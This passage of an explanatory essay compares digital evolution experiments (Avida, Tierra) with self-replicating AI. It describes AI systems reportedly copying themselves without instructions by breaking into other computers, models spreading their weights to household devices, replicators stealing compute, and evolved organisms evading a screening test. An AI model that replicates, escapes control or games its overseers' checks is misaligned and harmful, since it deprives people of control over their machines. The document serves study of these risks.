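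| Share of copies with a mutation | Working copies of A per unit time | Working copies of B per unit time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 91% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

In this example, B wins only when more than about 91 per cent of copies contain a mutation. If the difference in speed were smaller, B could win at a lower percentage.

The phrase "survival of the flattest" comes from biologists' picture of a map on which every possible program is a point and its height is its fitness. A mutation moves a program to a neighbouring point. A fast but fragile program stands on a steep peak, where nearly every mutation greatly lowers its fitness. A slower, robust program stands on a low plateau, where its mutants are almost as fit as it is. At high mutation rates most organisms are mutants, so the average height around a program matters more than its own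 height. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) use a very simplified model in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* to show that crossing the error threshold is a similar event, in which the mutants displace the faster type because further errors harm them less.

Wilke and Adami did not know exactly how digital organisms became robust. The organisms grew no longer but usually became slower, and they apparently rearranged their code to include some redundancy and gave up highly optimised functions. It was also unclear how far the result extended beyond Avida. Caltech, where much of the team worked, reported that the researchers expected asexual bacteria to behave in much the same way. Two years later, Wilke and Adami wrote that virologists still had no clear experimental evidence of slower viruses displacing faster ones because they were more robust.

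### Screening out the faster mutants

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts how Charles Ofria, while studying high mutation rates, wanted to measure the benefit of robustness alone. Avida's organisms also copy themselves faster as they evolve rewarded tasks, so he tried to stop copying speed from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, Avida deleted it.

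Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. They seemed unable to reproduce in the test, so Avida did not count them as faster than their parents and did not remove them. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves faster than before.

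Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main population. This helped, but speeds kept rising because some organisms had evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then benefit from the task. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

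Ofria's screening removed mutants that copied faster under the test's inputs, so mutants that were faster only under other inputs had an advantage. Random errors made copying depend on the inputs, and selection spread that dependence without the organisms needing any understanding of the test. The final method left much less room for this because it compared organisms with their ancestors as they lived, instead of relying on a single trial elsewhere.

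### Why selection lowers the error rate too far

Experimenters normally fix the mutation rate in Avida. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), Clune, Misevic and colleagues let it evolve to see whether selection would find the best rate.

The experimenters first looked for the best mutation rate in Avida. Populations of 3,600 organisms, each with 100 instructions, evolved for about 15,000 generations at one of 15 fixed rates. Each of 77 logical operations doubled the speed of an organism that performed it. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per copy. At that rate only about 1 per cent of copies are exact, so the population depends almost entirely on mutants that still work. Tierra's communities often collapsed at a ninth of this rate. A likely reason is that Avida's organisms had plenty of spare code for mutations to hit, whereas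 Ray's runs favoured small programs with little spare code.

Clune and colleagues then gave each organism its own mutation rate, which its offspring inherited with small random changes. Some populations started at 10 mutations per copy and others at 0.001. Selection pushed the high rates down past the best value to far below it. The low rates rose for a time but stayed at less than a hundredth of the best value. Populations held at the best rate typically ended up more than 10^14 times as fit as their ancestor, while those that started high ended up about 40,000 times as fit and those that started low only about 17 times.

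To find out why, the researchers made two types of organism compete that differed only in mutation rate. One had the best long-term rate, and the other made no errors. The error-free type drove the other extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 contests. A high mutation rate produces damaged offspring in every generation, but useful mutations may take hundreds of generations to appear. By then the lineage that would have produced them is gone, and the winner can't improve because it never mutates.

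Which mutation rate evolves depends on how long a lineage has to wait for a useful mutation. Clune and colleagues showed this in a simplified version of Avida, where programs were ten letters long and they could set the fitness of each one. When each small change brought a gain, mutation rates evolved close to the best value. When a program had to pass through several harmful changes to reach a better design, a gap called a fitness valley, the rates evolved far below the best value. The researchers also ran 250 contests between a lineage with the best rate and one with a quarter of that rate, all starting on the near side of a valley. The lineage with the best rate took over in 149, the other took over in 24, and 77 were undecided after 300 generations. When one organism with the best rate started on the far side, which removed the wait, its lineage took over in 242 contests and lost none.

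Living things never reach a mutation rate of zero. Clune and colleagues expect that accurate copying takes extra resources, which should keep natural mutation rates higher than Avida's. LaBar and colleagues add that even proofreading enzymes cannot copy perfectly every time. A computer can copy a file perfectly using very few resources, so these limits may not apply when the replicator is an AI model.

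### Ways to copy a language model

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and a small amount of code that runs them. The simplest way to reproduce one is to copy the file of weights. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes an AI program that spreads by itself and would either carry this file or download it again from a public site. Either way the copy is exact, so such a model, like Core War's copiers, reproduces without evolving.

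Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden, who had worked with LaBar on Avida's random replicators, looked for ways of copying that do allow evolution. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compares five:

| How the model reproduces | What the offspring inherits | Where changes come from | What a copy takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | Copying a file |
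| Writing out a text that trains a new model | The text | Errors in writing the text | Training a small model |
| Copying the weights with random changes | The changed weights | The copying program | Copying a file |
| Teaching a new model | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the text | Billions of words of training data and days of computing |
| Copying the weights and training the copy further | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One further training run |

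Hintze tested the middle three. Others had already demonstrated file copying, and the last method remains untested.

### Models that train their offspring

In the second method, the inherited text, which Hintze calls the genome, serves as both code and training data. A program called the box runs the text as code, which builds a new model and trains it to write out the same text. The box then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!", and the output becomes the genome of the next generation. Because a language model picks each character with some randomness, it sometimes writes the wrong one, and these errors are the mutations. The box supplies the computer, applies the same rules to every model, and prevents models from reading each other's files, so that an offspring cannot simply copy its parent's weights.

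The AI system Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, a text of 1,791 characters that trains a model with about 1.2 million weights. In each of three successive generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring texts were exact copies. Every error was fatal. One was a misspelling in the name of the file where the new model had to be saved, so the box could not find it. To test whether errors could be inherited, Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores. In one comment, "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 offspring of that model had the same error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

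Hintze also asked other AI systems to write such a genome. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven openly available models with 14 to 32 billion weights. Hintze also ran 18 models locally, most of them smaller, and none succeeded.

To test selection, Hintze built a model that copied itself badly and ran one population of 100. The genome contained 48 "genes", comment lines that together set the model's size and training details, so a mutation could change these slightly without breaking the code. Each model could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations, part for its own training and one trillion for each offspring, so a model that needed fewer operations to train had more offspring. The box then picked 100 of all the offspring at random for the next generation.

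Only about 5.5 per cent of the ancestor's copies were exact. After 16 generations the figure was 92 per cent. Two mutations explain most of the rise. Each deleted a line break, which merged two genes into a line that made no sense and so disabled both:

| Model | Operations for its own training (trillions) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
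| After both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made the model slightly larger and allowed it to train for longer. The mutant had fewer offspring than the ancestor, but six times as many of them were exact copies. The second mutation made each training step change the weights more, which improved the copying further and reduced the computation needed for training. All 88 models that could reproduce in the last generation descended from a model with both mutations. The population had nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when only seven to 12 of its 100 members could reproduce.

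In an earlier run, selection ignored whether the copies worked, and the chance of becoming a parent depended only on how little compute a model used in training. In generation 17, a mutant with broken genes, which barely trained, took 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. The selection rule contributed a good deal to this extinction. In Tierra, a program that finished quickly but made useless copies would get no such bonus, and its neighbours would go on reproducing.

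### What selection keeps and what it loses

A model that only copies itself is of little use, so Hintze added other content to the genome and followed single lineages for longer. One genome contained a short story as comments, and selection favored accurate copying that used little computation. The lineage reduced the computation needed per copy more than 20,000-fold and in the process lost its attention layer, which lets a language model relate one word to another. It could do without this layer because a table of which character belongs in which position is enough to reproduce a fixed text. The story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Tierra's programs similarly shed code whenever being smaller was an advantage.

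Another genome contained 100 questions with their answers, which the model learned in training. Nothing rewarded correct answers. After 300 steps, copying errors had altered 26 of the lines, and the model answered 84 questions correctly instead of 100.

The third lineage did learn something new. Its genome included 64 letters that steered a simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Hintze's training code randomly changed about one in 16 of these letters and left the rest of the genome the same, so the model learned to vary the letters and copy everything else faithfully. Selection depended only on the agent's score, which rose from 47.5 to 100 per cent in 107 steps, or 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. That was about as fast as the same search without a language model.

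Directing the errors at the part that needed to change kept most of them from damaging the copying code, which avoided the conflict that Clune and colleagues had found. But parts of the copying code still decayed. An early mutation doubled the computing needed for each copy, and a later one left the model unable to write three of the 12 possible letters.

### Populations that switched mutation off

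In the third method, Hintze had models inherit their weights. Each model wrote a program that copied its weights with occasional random changes. The model's output also included a controller for the block-catching task, and models with better controllers had more offspring. Hintze evolved 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, about one of a model's 10,761 weights changed per copy.

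The results were poor at every rate of copying errors. The ancestor's controller handled half the trials correctly, and the models that could still reproduce averaged only 57 to 60 per cent. Most changes that affected the text were in its copying code, which was much longer than the controller. Damage built up faster than selection could remove it, and at the highest rate most populations died out.

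Twelve of the populations at that rate survived in another way. In each, a mutation had independently inserted a hash sign and a zero into the line that changed the weights. In this programming language, a hash sign turns the rest of a line into a comment, so the models copied their weights exactly. Models that made exact copies never had fatally damaged children, so their descendants took over, as the error-free organisms did in Avida. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 further populations died out, either from accumulated damage or because too few models produced changed offspring.

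Freezing happened only at the highest of the four rates, and in 12 of 100 populations. But it shows that a model can remove its own source of variation if the code that makes changes also evolves. Hintze tested only a few designs and leaves open whether a better one could avoid both freezing and collapse.

### Teaching a real model

The models so far were tiny and contained almost no knowledge. A useful language model contains far more knowledge than it could write out as one text, so Hintze tested whether a real one could pass its knowledge on by teaching. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest real language models, with 0.6 billion weights. Hintze first trained it to recite a genome, because it was too small to write one itself.

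When the box runs this genome, the parent generates large amounts of text. A new model, the child, starts with random weights and learns to match the parent's probabilities for each next word. It also learns the genome. Hintze tested children trained on 25 million to 2 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process.

The child inherited the genome well, but much less of the parent's knowledge. From about a billion training tokens onward, most of the child's own copies of the genome worked and many were exact, and one child's genome was used to train a grandchild. After 2 billion tokens, the child beat random guessing on seven standard tests by about a third as much as its parent did. It kept more of what the parent predicted with high confidence, and less of material unlike the text the parent tends to produce.

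Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, finds that this kind of loss closely matches genetic drift, in which a small population loses gene variants by chance. The two follow the same mathematics in a minimal model where a learner trains only on its parent's output. Adding real data acts like immigration, which brings lost variants back, and the amount of real data matters more than its share of the total.

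The other obstacle is expense. Two billion tokens took about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor that rents for $100 to $200 over that time, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days per child. Hintze calculates that 100 such children would occupy one consumer card for about four and a half years and calls this infeasible for now. That holds for an amateur, but a company could afford the roughly $50,000 to $100,000 that one generation of 100 would cost at the same H200 rental price.

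More training might not close the gap in knowledge. The curve that best fits the test results levels off at about 41 per cent of the parent's lead, although a straight line fits them as well. Hintze also predicts that a child with 10 billion tokens would know about two thirds of what its parent knows. That prediction does not match the curve and probably comes from another measure, such as a set of 100 factual questions.

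### Hintze's conclusion

Hintze concludes that a language model can be a Darwinian replicator and that its way of copying itself decides what can evolve. Tiny models can already evolve to do a single job, such as catching blocks, and Hintze warns that someone could instead select one to exploit a security weakness. Large models are unlikely to evolve in this way, because teaching takes a lot of resources and loses knowledge, while copying weights favors exact copies. No single model can yet both write a working genome and be copied by teaching, since the smallest system that wrote one had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the one that could be copied by teaching.

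An AI system designed the first genomes, so the experiments do not show how such a replicator could arise without a designer. The models also relied on the box for everything they needed to run, as a virus relies on its host cell. Hintze measured only the first generation of teaching, so the prediction that each further generation would lose more knowledge is untested.

The remaining possibility is a model that copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy on texts it has inherited and altered. Hintze calls this Lamarckian, after the idea that organisms pass on traits acquired during their lives. A related method already works to some extent. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights improves itself by editing its weights, while smaller models either make no edit or damage themselves. Later copies of the weights would include such edits,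 so a lineage could keep changing without any copying errors.

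## What would a population of AI models compete for on real machines?

Hintze's language models ran in a sandbox that supplied the computer. Outside a sandbox, a program that copies itself first has to get access to a machine. Ray brought digital organisms closer to that situation in the 1990s, when he ran Tierra across about 150 real computers and let the organisms move between them.

### Why Ray kept his organisms off real hardware

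Before he built Tierra, Ray wrote a program that copied itself on an ordinary computer. He took his plans to Los Alamos in October 1989, about a year after a student's worm had spread across the internet. Evolving programs could have been even harder to remove than the worm, so Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, two Los Alamos researchers, suggested running them on a simulated computer instead.

In 1995 Ray had to extend this protection to many machines at once. The *Containment* section of his plan, *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, compares a Tierran organism on a real computer to a Macintosh program on an IBM PC, or to the numbers in a spreadsheet, which won't start copying themselves. The new version would link the simulated computers into their own network, and organisms could move around this network but not the real one.

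A person had to install Tierra on each machine, and the simulator did not copy itself, mutate or travel. Organisms could use only the memory it set aside for them and the processor time it received. This is a good argument that their code was contained, but it leaves out a problem that did arise, the real network traffic organisms caused when they moved or requested information about other machines.

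### Tierra on 150 computers

*Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* (Ray, 1998) describes Ray's search for conditions in which a complicated program could beat a small, fast one. Real machines seemed promising because their spare processor time varies from place to place and from hour to hour. Ray ran Tierra at low priority, so the organisms got only the cycles that other programs left over. Tierra stopped for ten minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse, and an organism sent to a stopped machine died. Over 48 hours, 37 per cent of the speed readings from 148 machines were zero.

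Ray also added an "apocalypse", which killed everything on one machine at random intervals. Sooner or later it wiped out any lineage that stayed in one place.

The organism that Ray wrote to start these runs had ten threads. A thread is the equivalent of a process in Core War, and Ray thought of threads as the cells of a many-celled body. Two of them copied the program. The other eight looked for a good place to send the offspring:

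1. Each thread read a report on a different machine, which gave the machine's speed and the number of organisms on it.
2. The threads compared the machines in pairs by dividing speed by the number of organisms, and kept the better one. Three rounds reduced eight machines to one.
3. They did this twice while the other two threads were copying, carrying the first winner over, so they compared 15 machines in all.
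4. The newborn went to the winning machine, and its code disappeared from the parent's.

Dividing a machine's instructions per second by its number of organisms estimates how many cycles each organism will get per second. A machine that runs 9,000 instructions per second for 300 organisms gives each one 30, while a slower machine that runs 4,000 for 80 organisms gives each one 50.

### What evolved on the network

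For about a year, evolution kept removing the sensing threads, usually within a day. In a typical result described by Ray, the organism had 256 threads, the system's maximum, and used all of them for copying. It gave birth where it was, then moved to a machine picked at random. It used only 125 bytes of its 4,352-byte genome, and it copied the whole genome in a fifth of the time the original organism needed to copy 320 bytes.

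The scheduler helps to explain the extra threads. An organism's turn was its time slice multiplied by its number of threads, so 256 threads brought 256 times as many cycles as one thread would. In Core War, splitting into more processes brings a program no extra time.

At the end of October 1997, Ray and his colleagues found a bug that had sent every organism reports on the same few machines, leaving out about 90 per cent of the network. After they fixed this and some other faults, the sensing threads survived indefinitely. The copying and sensing groups stayed small, with between four and 32 threads each. Ray also saw genes duplicate, with one copy serving the copying threads and the other the sensing threads, and the two copies then slowly diverged. Organisms evolved many different rules for choosing a machine.

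Ray concluded that knowing where to go was worth the extra code and threads. The bug had given him nearly a controlled experiment, since the same organism lost its sensory abilities when they were useless and kept them when they worked. The comparison is imperfect because the first successful run used 60 machines at one site, while many earlier tests had covered about 140 in Japan, the United States and Europe.

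Ray's larger hope was that new kinds of thread would evolve, but in 1998 he reported that none had. He later described, in *Evolution of Complexity*, organisms whose sensing threads had divided their work between two groups, making three kinds of thread instead of two. This only slightly qualifies Standish's conclusion that the organisms did not become more complex. Ray warned that differences between threads can be trivial and that judging them takes a lot of interpretation.

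The network tests also had problems because Ray had not limited the organisms' use of the network. Mutants appeared that requested ever fresher reports on other machines, and the number of such messages grew a hundredfold or more. Ray's team made the instruction that sent them take ten cycles instead of one, and finally removed it. In February 1997 the project returned to local testing after a complaint about congestion. In a larger test that August, Tierra still accounted for up to half of all traffic in and out of some sites. The organisms competed for cycles and memory, but using the network took almost none of either, so selection did little to limit their traffic.

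### Who supplies the processor time

Network Tierra's organisms ran on processor time that the machines' owners had donated. An AI replicator, meaning an AI system that sets up running copies of itself without a person doing it, could not count on donated time.

| | Core War | Tierra | Avida | AI replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What copies use up** | Turns and memory cells | Processor cycles and memory | Processor cycles and places on the grid | Time on processors or graphics chips, memory, network capacity, often money |
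| **Who hands it out** | The simulator, equally to both sides | The slicer, to every living program | The scheduler, in proportion to merit | The owners of the machines |
| **What a copy costs** | 18 instructions for MICE | 839 cycles for the ancestor's first copy | About 190 cycles for the ancestor of the 2003 experiment | Sending a file of several gigabytes, and finding a machine that can run it |
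| **What ends a copy** | Executing a DAT, or the end of the battle | The reaper, once memory is full | A newborn placed in its cell | An owner who removes it, unpaid rent, or a broken machine |

Tierra gives every living program free processor time, so a lineage gets more of it by making copies. On a real machine, a second copy of a model has to share the chip that the first was using alone, much as a Core War warrior's processes share its turns. A population of AI replicators can increase its computing power only by reaching more machines. Those machines belong to other people, so the replicators have to buy time on them, earn it by doing work people will pay for, or steal it.

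An AI replicator may need far more resources to keep running than to reproduce, whereas Tierra's ancestor spent most of its life making a single copy. A model with 9 billion weights fills about 9 gigabytes if each weight takes one byte, and a connection of 20 megabits per second can transfer that in an hour. The copy then takes up memory for as long as it runs, even when idle.

### Servers that pay their own rent

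Money also differs from processor cycles because a program can save it and pass it on. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, used this to build a fleet of rented servers that reproduce. The servers, which distribute freely licensed videos, follow fixed rules and contain no language model, so they are not AI replicators. They do show what living on rent involves. Each server has its own Bitcoin and applies these rules every 12 hours:

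- If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its money to the richest other server and waits for its lease to end.
- If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
- If it could pay for a new server and still keep a safe reserve, it rents one, installs the software there and gives it 40 per cent of its remaining money.

The standard reserve is 90 days of rent. Each server inherits a "caution" value from its parent, with a small random change, and this value adjusts the reserve to between 81 and 114 days. The fleet therefore meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

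Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the servers' actual code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a market for rented servers. With a lump sum of €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it ran 40 to 80 servers over 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths.

The cost of renting servers explains why the first fleet failed. Even if all 33 servers had run for the full 153 days, they would have provided about 5,050 server-days, so each server-day cost at least €2. At that price, the same money could have kept a single server that never reproduced running for more than 13 years. A new copy in Tierra receives its own processor cycles, but a new server only adds rent unless it also earns money. The researchers had to simulate the earnings, so whether real users would pay enough remains unknown.

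Selection favored less cautious servers. They reproduced faster when income was high, and the cautious ones did not survive better when income paused, although the researchers had expected them to. Caution may not have helped because the most cautious servers held only about a month more rent in reserve than the least cautious.

The fleet was also less independent than you might think from its finances. Each server checked a shared code store once a minute and installed any change it found, so whoever controlled the store could alter or stop every server. Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge that a real fleet would need protection against malicious changes, and a system for voting on changes was in development.

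### Small models on household devices

Tests of AI models have focused on whether they can carry out the steps of replication. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running for a long time. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many parts of replication and were improving quickly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

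By October 2026 the assessment had changed. Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, tested whether a model could spread without data centres by using cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens. They wrote that earlier work had already shown AI agents breaking into other computers on a network and copying a model's weights onto them.

The main limit they found is that smaller models fit on more machines but are less skilled. A model with 9 billion weights got itself, or a model like it, running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. But models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps separately and still made mistakes when they had to do them all in a row. The stronger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and models better than it completed the whole sequence. At one byte per weight, even a model with 30 billion weights needs 30 gigabytes of memory, far more than a television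 box has.

Small models are closing this gap. Zhou and Freeman projected that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and that small replicators might be possible soon after. However, the tests were easier than real conditions because the researchers had removed some security steps, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

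Such a replicator might take days to double its numbers, whereas a single Tierran ancestor filled Ray's soup in about two minutes. If the population doubles every three days when nobody removes any copies, each copy produces another about every 4.3 days, and the population shrinks if the average copy lasts less time than that. Zhou and Freeman worry that removal could be difficult, because the copies would be scattered over many owners' devices with no central point to switch off.

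### When additions outpace losses

The physicists Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, put this race between additions and losses into an equation. They count a unit as a running AI system that can help to add more units. A copied file does not count, and a controller with its subagents counts as one unit. Time passes in intervals, each as long as an average attempt to add units. Let N be the number of units, q the chance that a unit's attempt succeeds, κ the average number of units a success adds, and μ the share of units lost per interval. If the units work separately:

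**expected change in N per interval = N(κq − μ)**

The population grows only if q, the chance of success, is greater than μ ÷ κ. If each success adds one unit (κ = 1) and a fifth of all units disappear in each interval (μ = 0.2), the threshold is 20 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of success, 100 units gain 10 and lose 20 in an interval. With a 30 per cent chance, they gain 30 and lose 20. The threshold is the same for any population size, because gains and losses are both proportional to the number of units.

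Collaboration changes this. Crawley and Tanaka assume that all the units now make one joint attempt, which on success adds κ units for every existing one. They picture the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, in which the units explore different branches and share what they find. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the work, so doubling the number of units deepens the search by only a fixed amount, and they assume that each small gain in depth solves a fixed share of the cases that still fail. If a group of size M succeeds with probability p, a group of size N fails with probability:

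**(1 − p) × (N ÷ M)^−β**

The exponent β measures how much the units gain from working together. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 units, which succeed 10 per cent of the time, and β is 0.035, so doubling the group cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4 per cent. With the same κ and μ as before, this gives:

| Units | Chance of success | Expected to be added | Expected to be lost |
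|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 15.6 | 20 |
| 463 | 20% | 93 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 221 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 2,816 | 2,000 |

The tested group would die out, but a group of more than 463 would be expected to grow, even though its individual units are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee. In 1932, he and a colleague found that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. Koonin and colleagues' host molecules have a similar weakness because they need one another to reproduce, but Tierra's ancestor does not.

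A population of 463 units keeps its size only on average, and a typical one would shrink. Because all the units share one attempt, the population either grows by 80 per cent or shrinks by 20 per cent in each interval. Five intervals usually bring four failures and one success, which reduce 463 units to about 341. The average holds steady only because a few lucky populations grow very large. With these numbers, a typical population would need about 7,800 units to keep its size. Several teams making separate attempts would reduce the effect of luck, but each team would be smaller and succeed less often.

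The threshold also depends heavily on β. It would be 86 units if β were 0.07 and about 13,400 if β were 0.0175. These cases are hard to tell apart with small tests. Groups of eight would succeed 5.5, 7.8 or 8.9 per cent of the time, depending on which of the three values of β is right, and distinguishing the last two rates would take thousands of attempts.

Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any present population is near a threshold. Their evidence for the shape of the curve comes from other kinds of task, such as software problems on which pass rates rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups on computer security tasks stop at 16 agents. They therefore propose that laboratories gradually increase the number of agents in controlled settings, measure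 how success grows, and re-estimate the threshold for each new model.

### When the machines run out

Crawley and Tanaka's equation assumes that κ stays constant, meaning that new machines and funds never become harder to find. In Tierra, that condition lasts for fewer than nine doublings, until the soup is full.

They suggest letting κ vary with N if resources become scarce. In the simplest version, κ falls in proportion to the share of usable machines already taken, so it is half its original value when half are occupied. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, a population in a world with 100,000 usable machines has a threshold of about 480 units and stops growing at around 36,000. In a world with 10,000 usable machines, the population cannot grow at any size. It comes closest to breaking even at about 1,100 units, but by then the shrinking supply of machines cancels what the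 units gain from working together.

Losses could also rise with population size, since a larger population is easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka mention this as a natural extension of the model, and it would raise the threshold and lower the ceiling.

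## Does digital evolution predict how AI replicators would behave?

Crawley and Tanaka's equation tracks the number of AI replicators and treats them all as alike. If copies differ and pass on their differences, some kinds will spread at the expense of others. Researchers have watched this happen in Tierra and Avida, and some biologists and AI safety researchers now use the results to predict what AI replicators would do. Critics object that people still decide which AI systems get copied.

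### The case for the comparison

In a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that competition among developers will supply much of the pressure. He expects selection to give AI systems the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources that evolved animals have.

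In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish two settings. In a breeder setting, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as farmers do with crops. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment, and whatever spreads well becomes common.

Tierra is an ecosystem in this sense, while Kumar and colleagues' search for Core War warriors is breeding. Avida falls between the two because its organisms copy themselves but the experimenter chooses which computations earn processor time.

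Accounts of the paper by The Brighter Side of News, in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, and by Szathmáry's institute, in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, show which evidence goes with which claim:

| Claim | Evidence in the paper | A limit of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Programs can evolve although nobody sets them a goal | Tierra's programs competed for memory and processor time | None for the claim itself, but Tierra's organisms soon ran out of new kinds of ability |
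| Selfish behaviour is the default in an ecosystem | Tierra's parasites, hyperparasites and cheats | They depended on Tierra's rules |
| Conflict drives complexity | Avida's hosts evolved harder computations alongside parasites | The researchers put the parasites in |
| Simple organisms can exploit cleverer ones | The rabies virus changes how mammals behave | No digital experiment tests this |
| Imperfect control selects for escape from control | Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics | Bacteria have very large populations and many generations |

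The experiments don't fully support the second claim. It holds everywhere if "selfish" only means that types that leave more copies become more common. If "selfish" means that programs exploit one another, Tierra supports the claim only under some settings. Ray's first parasite had no advantage over its host when time slices were proportional to length, and parasites cannot arise in standard Avida.

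*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* offers some support for reading these results more broadly. The review notes that different artificial worlds have produced the same kinds of interaction as nature, and suggests that both share the same set of possible interactions. Even so, a list of possible interactions doesn't predict which ones will occur in a given world, because that depends on the world's rules.

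Avida offers better evidence for the last claim than the table suggests. When Ofria tried to delete every fast-copying mutant, organisms evolved that copied slowly only when he tested them. Rainey (2023) cites this as an example of evolution thwarting researchers' intentions. Ofria was acting as a breeder, so the case also shows that a breeder with an imperfect test can lose control of the trait being bred.

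### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in 2025. Their abstract, reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), builds on Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. The more that people with foresight direct it, the less it resembles blind selection. They compare AI development to domestication. Just as breeders can select for docility, developers can select for obedience and helpfulness, so even a ruthless market need not produce selfish systems. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without supervision.

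Müller and colleagues object that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. The example is not very reassuring, because a chess program can only choose moves, while developers now select AI systems for writing code and operating computers, the skills replication requires.

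Another objection is that models whose weights anyone can download have no central breeder, because thousands of users copy and modify them. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from many uncoordinated breeders, and that breeders' varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. A criminal who selects a model for its ability to attack computers is still acting as a breeder, even though the result is harmful.

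The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code over successive versions. Müller and colleagues see it as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry answers that it is a form of selective breeding, because versions produce offspring according to their scores on coding tests that people chose. Boudry is right on that point, since a version that copied itself elsewhere would gain nothing under those rules.

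Domestication can be reversed. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, describes how domesticated organisms have repeatedly established themselves outside human care, although domestication can leave them less able to thrive there. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them.

### What computer viruses show

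Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue of feral AI. For decades they have copied themselves onto machines whose owners don't want them. But *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* notes that the viruses of the 1980s did not evolve, although they helped inspire digital evolution.

Computer viruses have had almost no usable variation, because ordinary computers copy files exactly and accidental changes usually break the code. Some viruses change their own code to evade antivirus software, but a programmer had to write the routine that makes the changes. New abilities have mostly come from programmers, just as Core War's warriors improved because players studied the winners.

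Boudry also expects feral AI to follow the pattern of computer viruses, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt it down. A new virus gains a temporary advantage, defenders update their software, and neither side has won for good. This history supports his prediction for attackers whose variants are written by people, at the speed people write code, but it is little evidence about a replicator that could write its own next version.

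### The reply, and Boudry's answer

Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary in PNAS in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, published the same month, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) first defended the breeder part of their argument. They argued that people can test complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so tests may never reveal a rare catastrophic failure. They also wrote that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and by breaking into other computers. They conceded that this did not come about through evolution, but said it opens the way to an ecosystem. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they want regulators to act before the evidence is conclusive.

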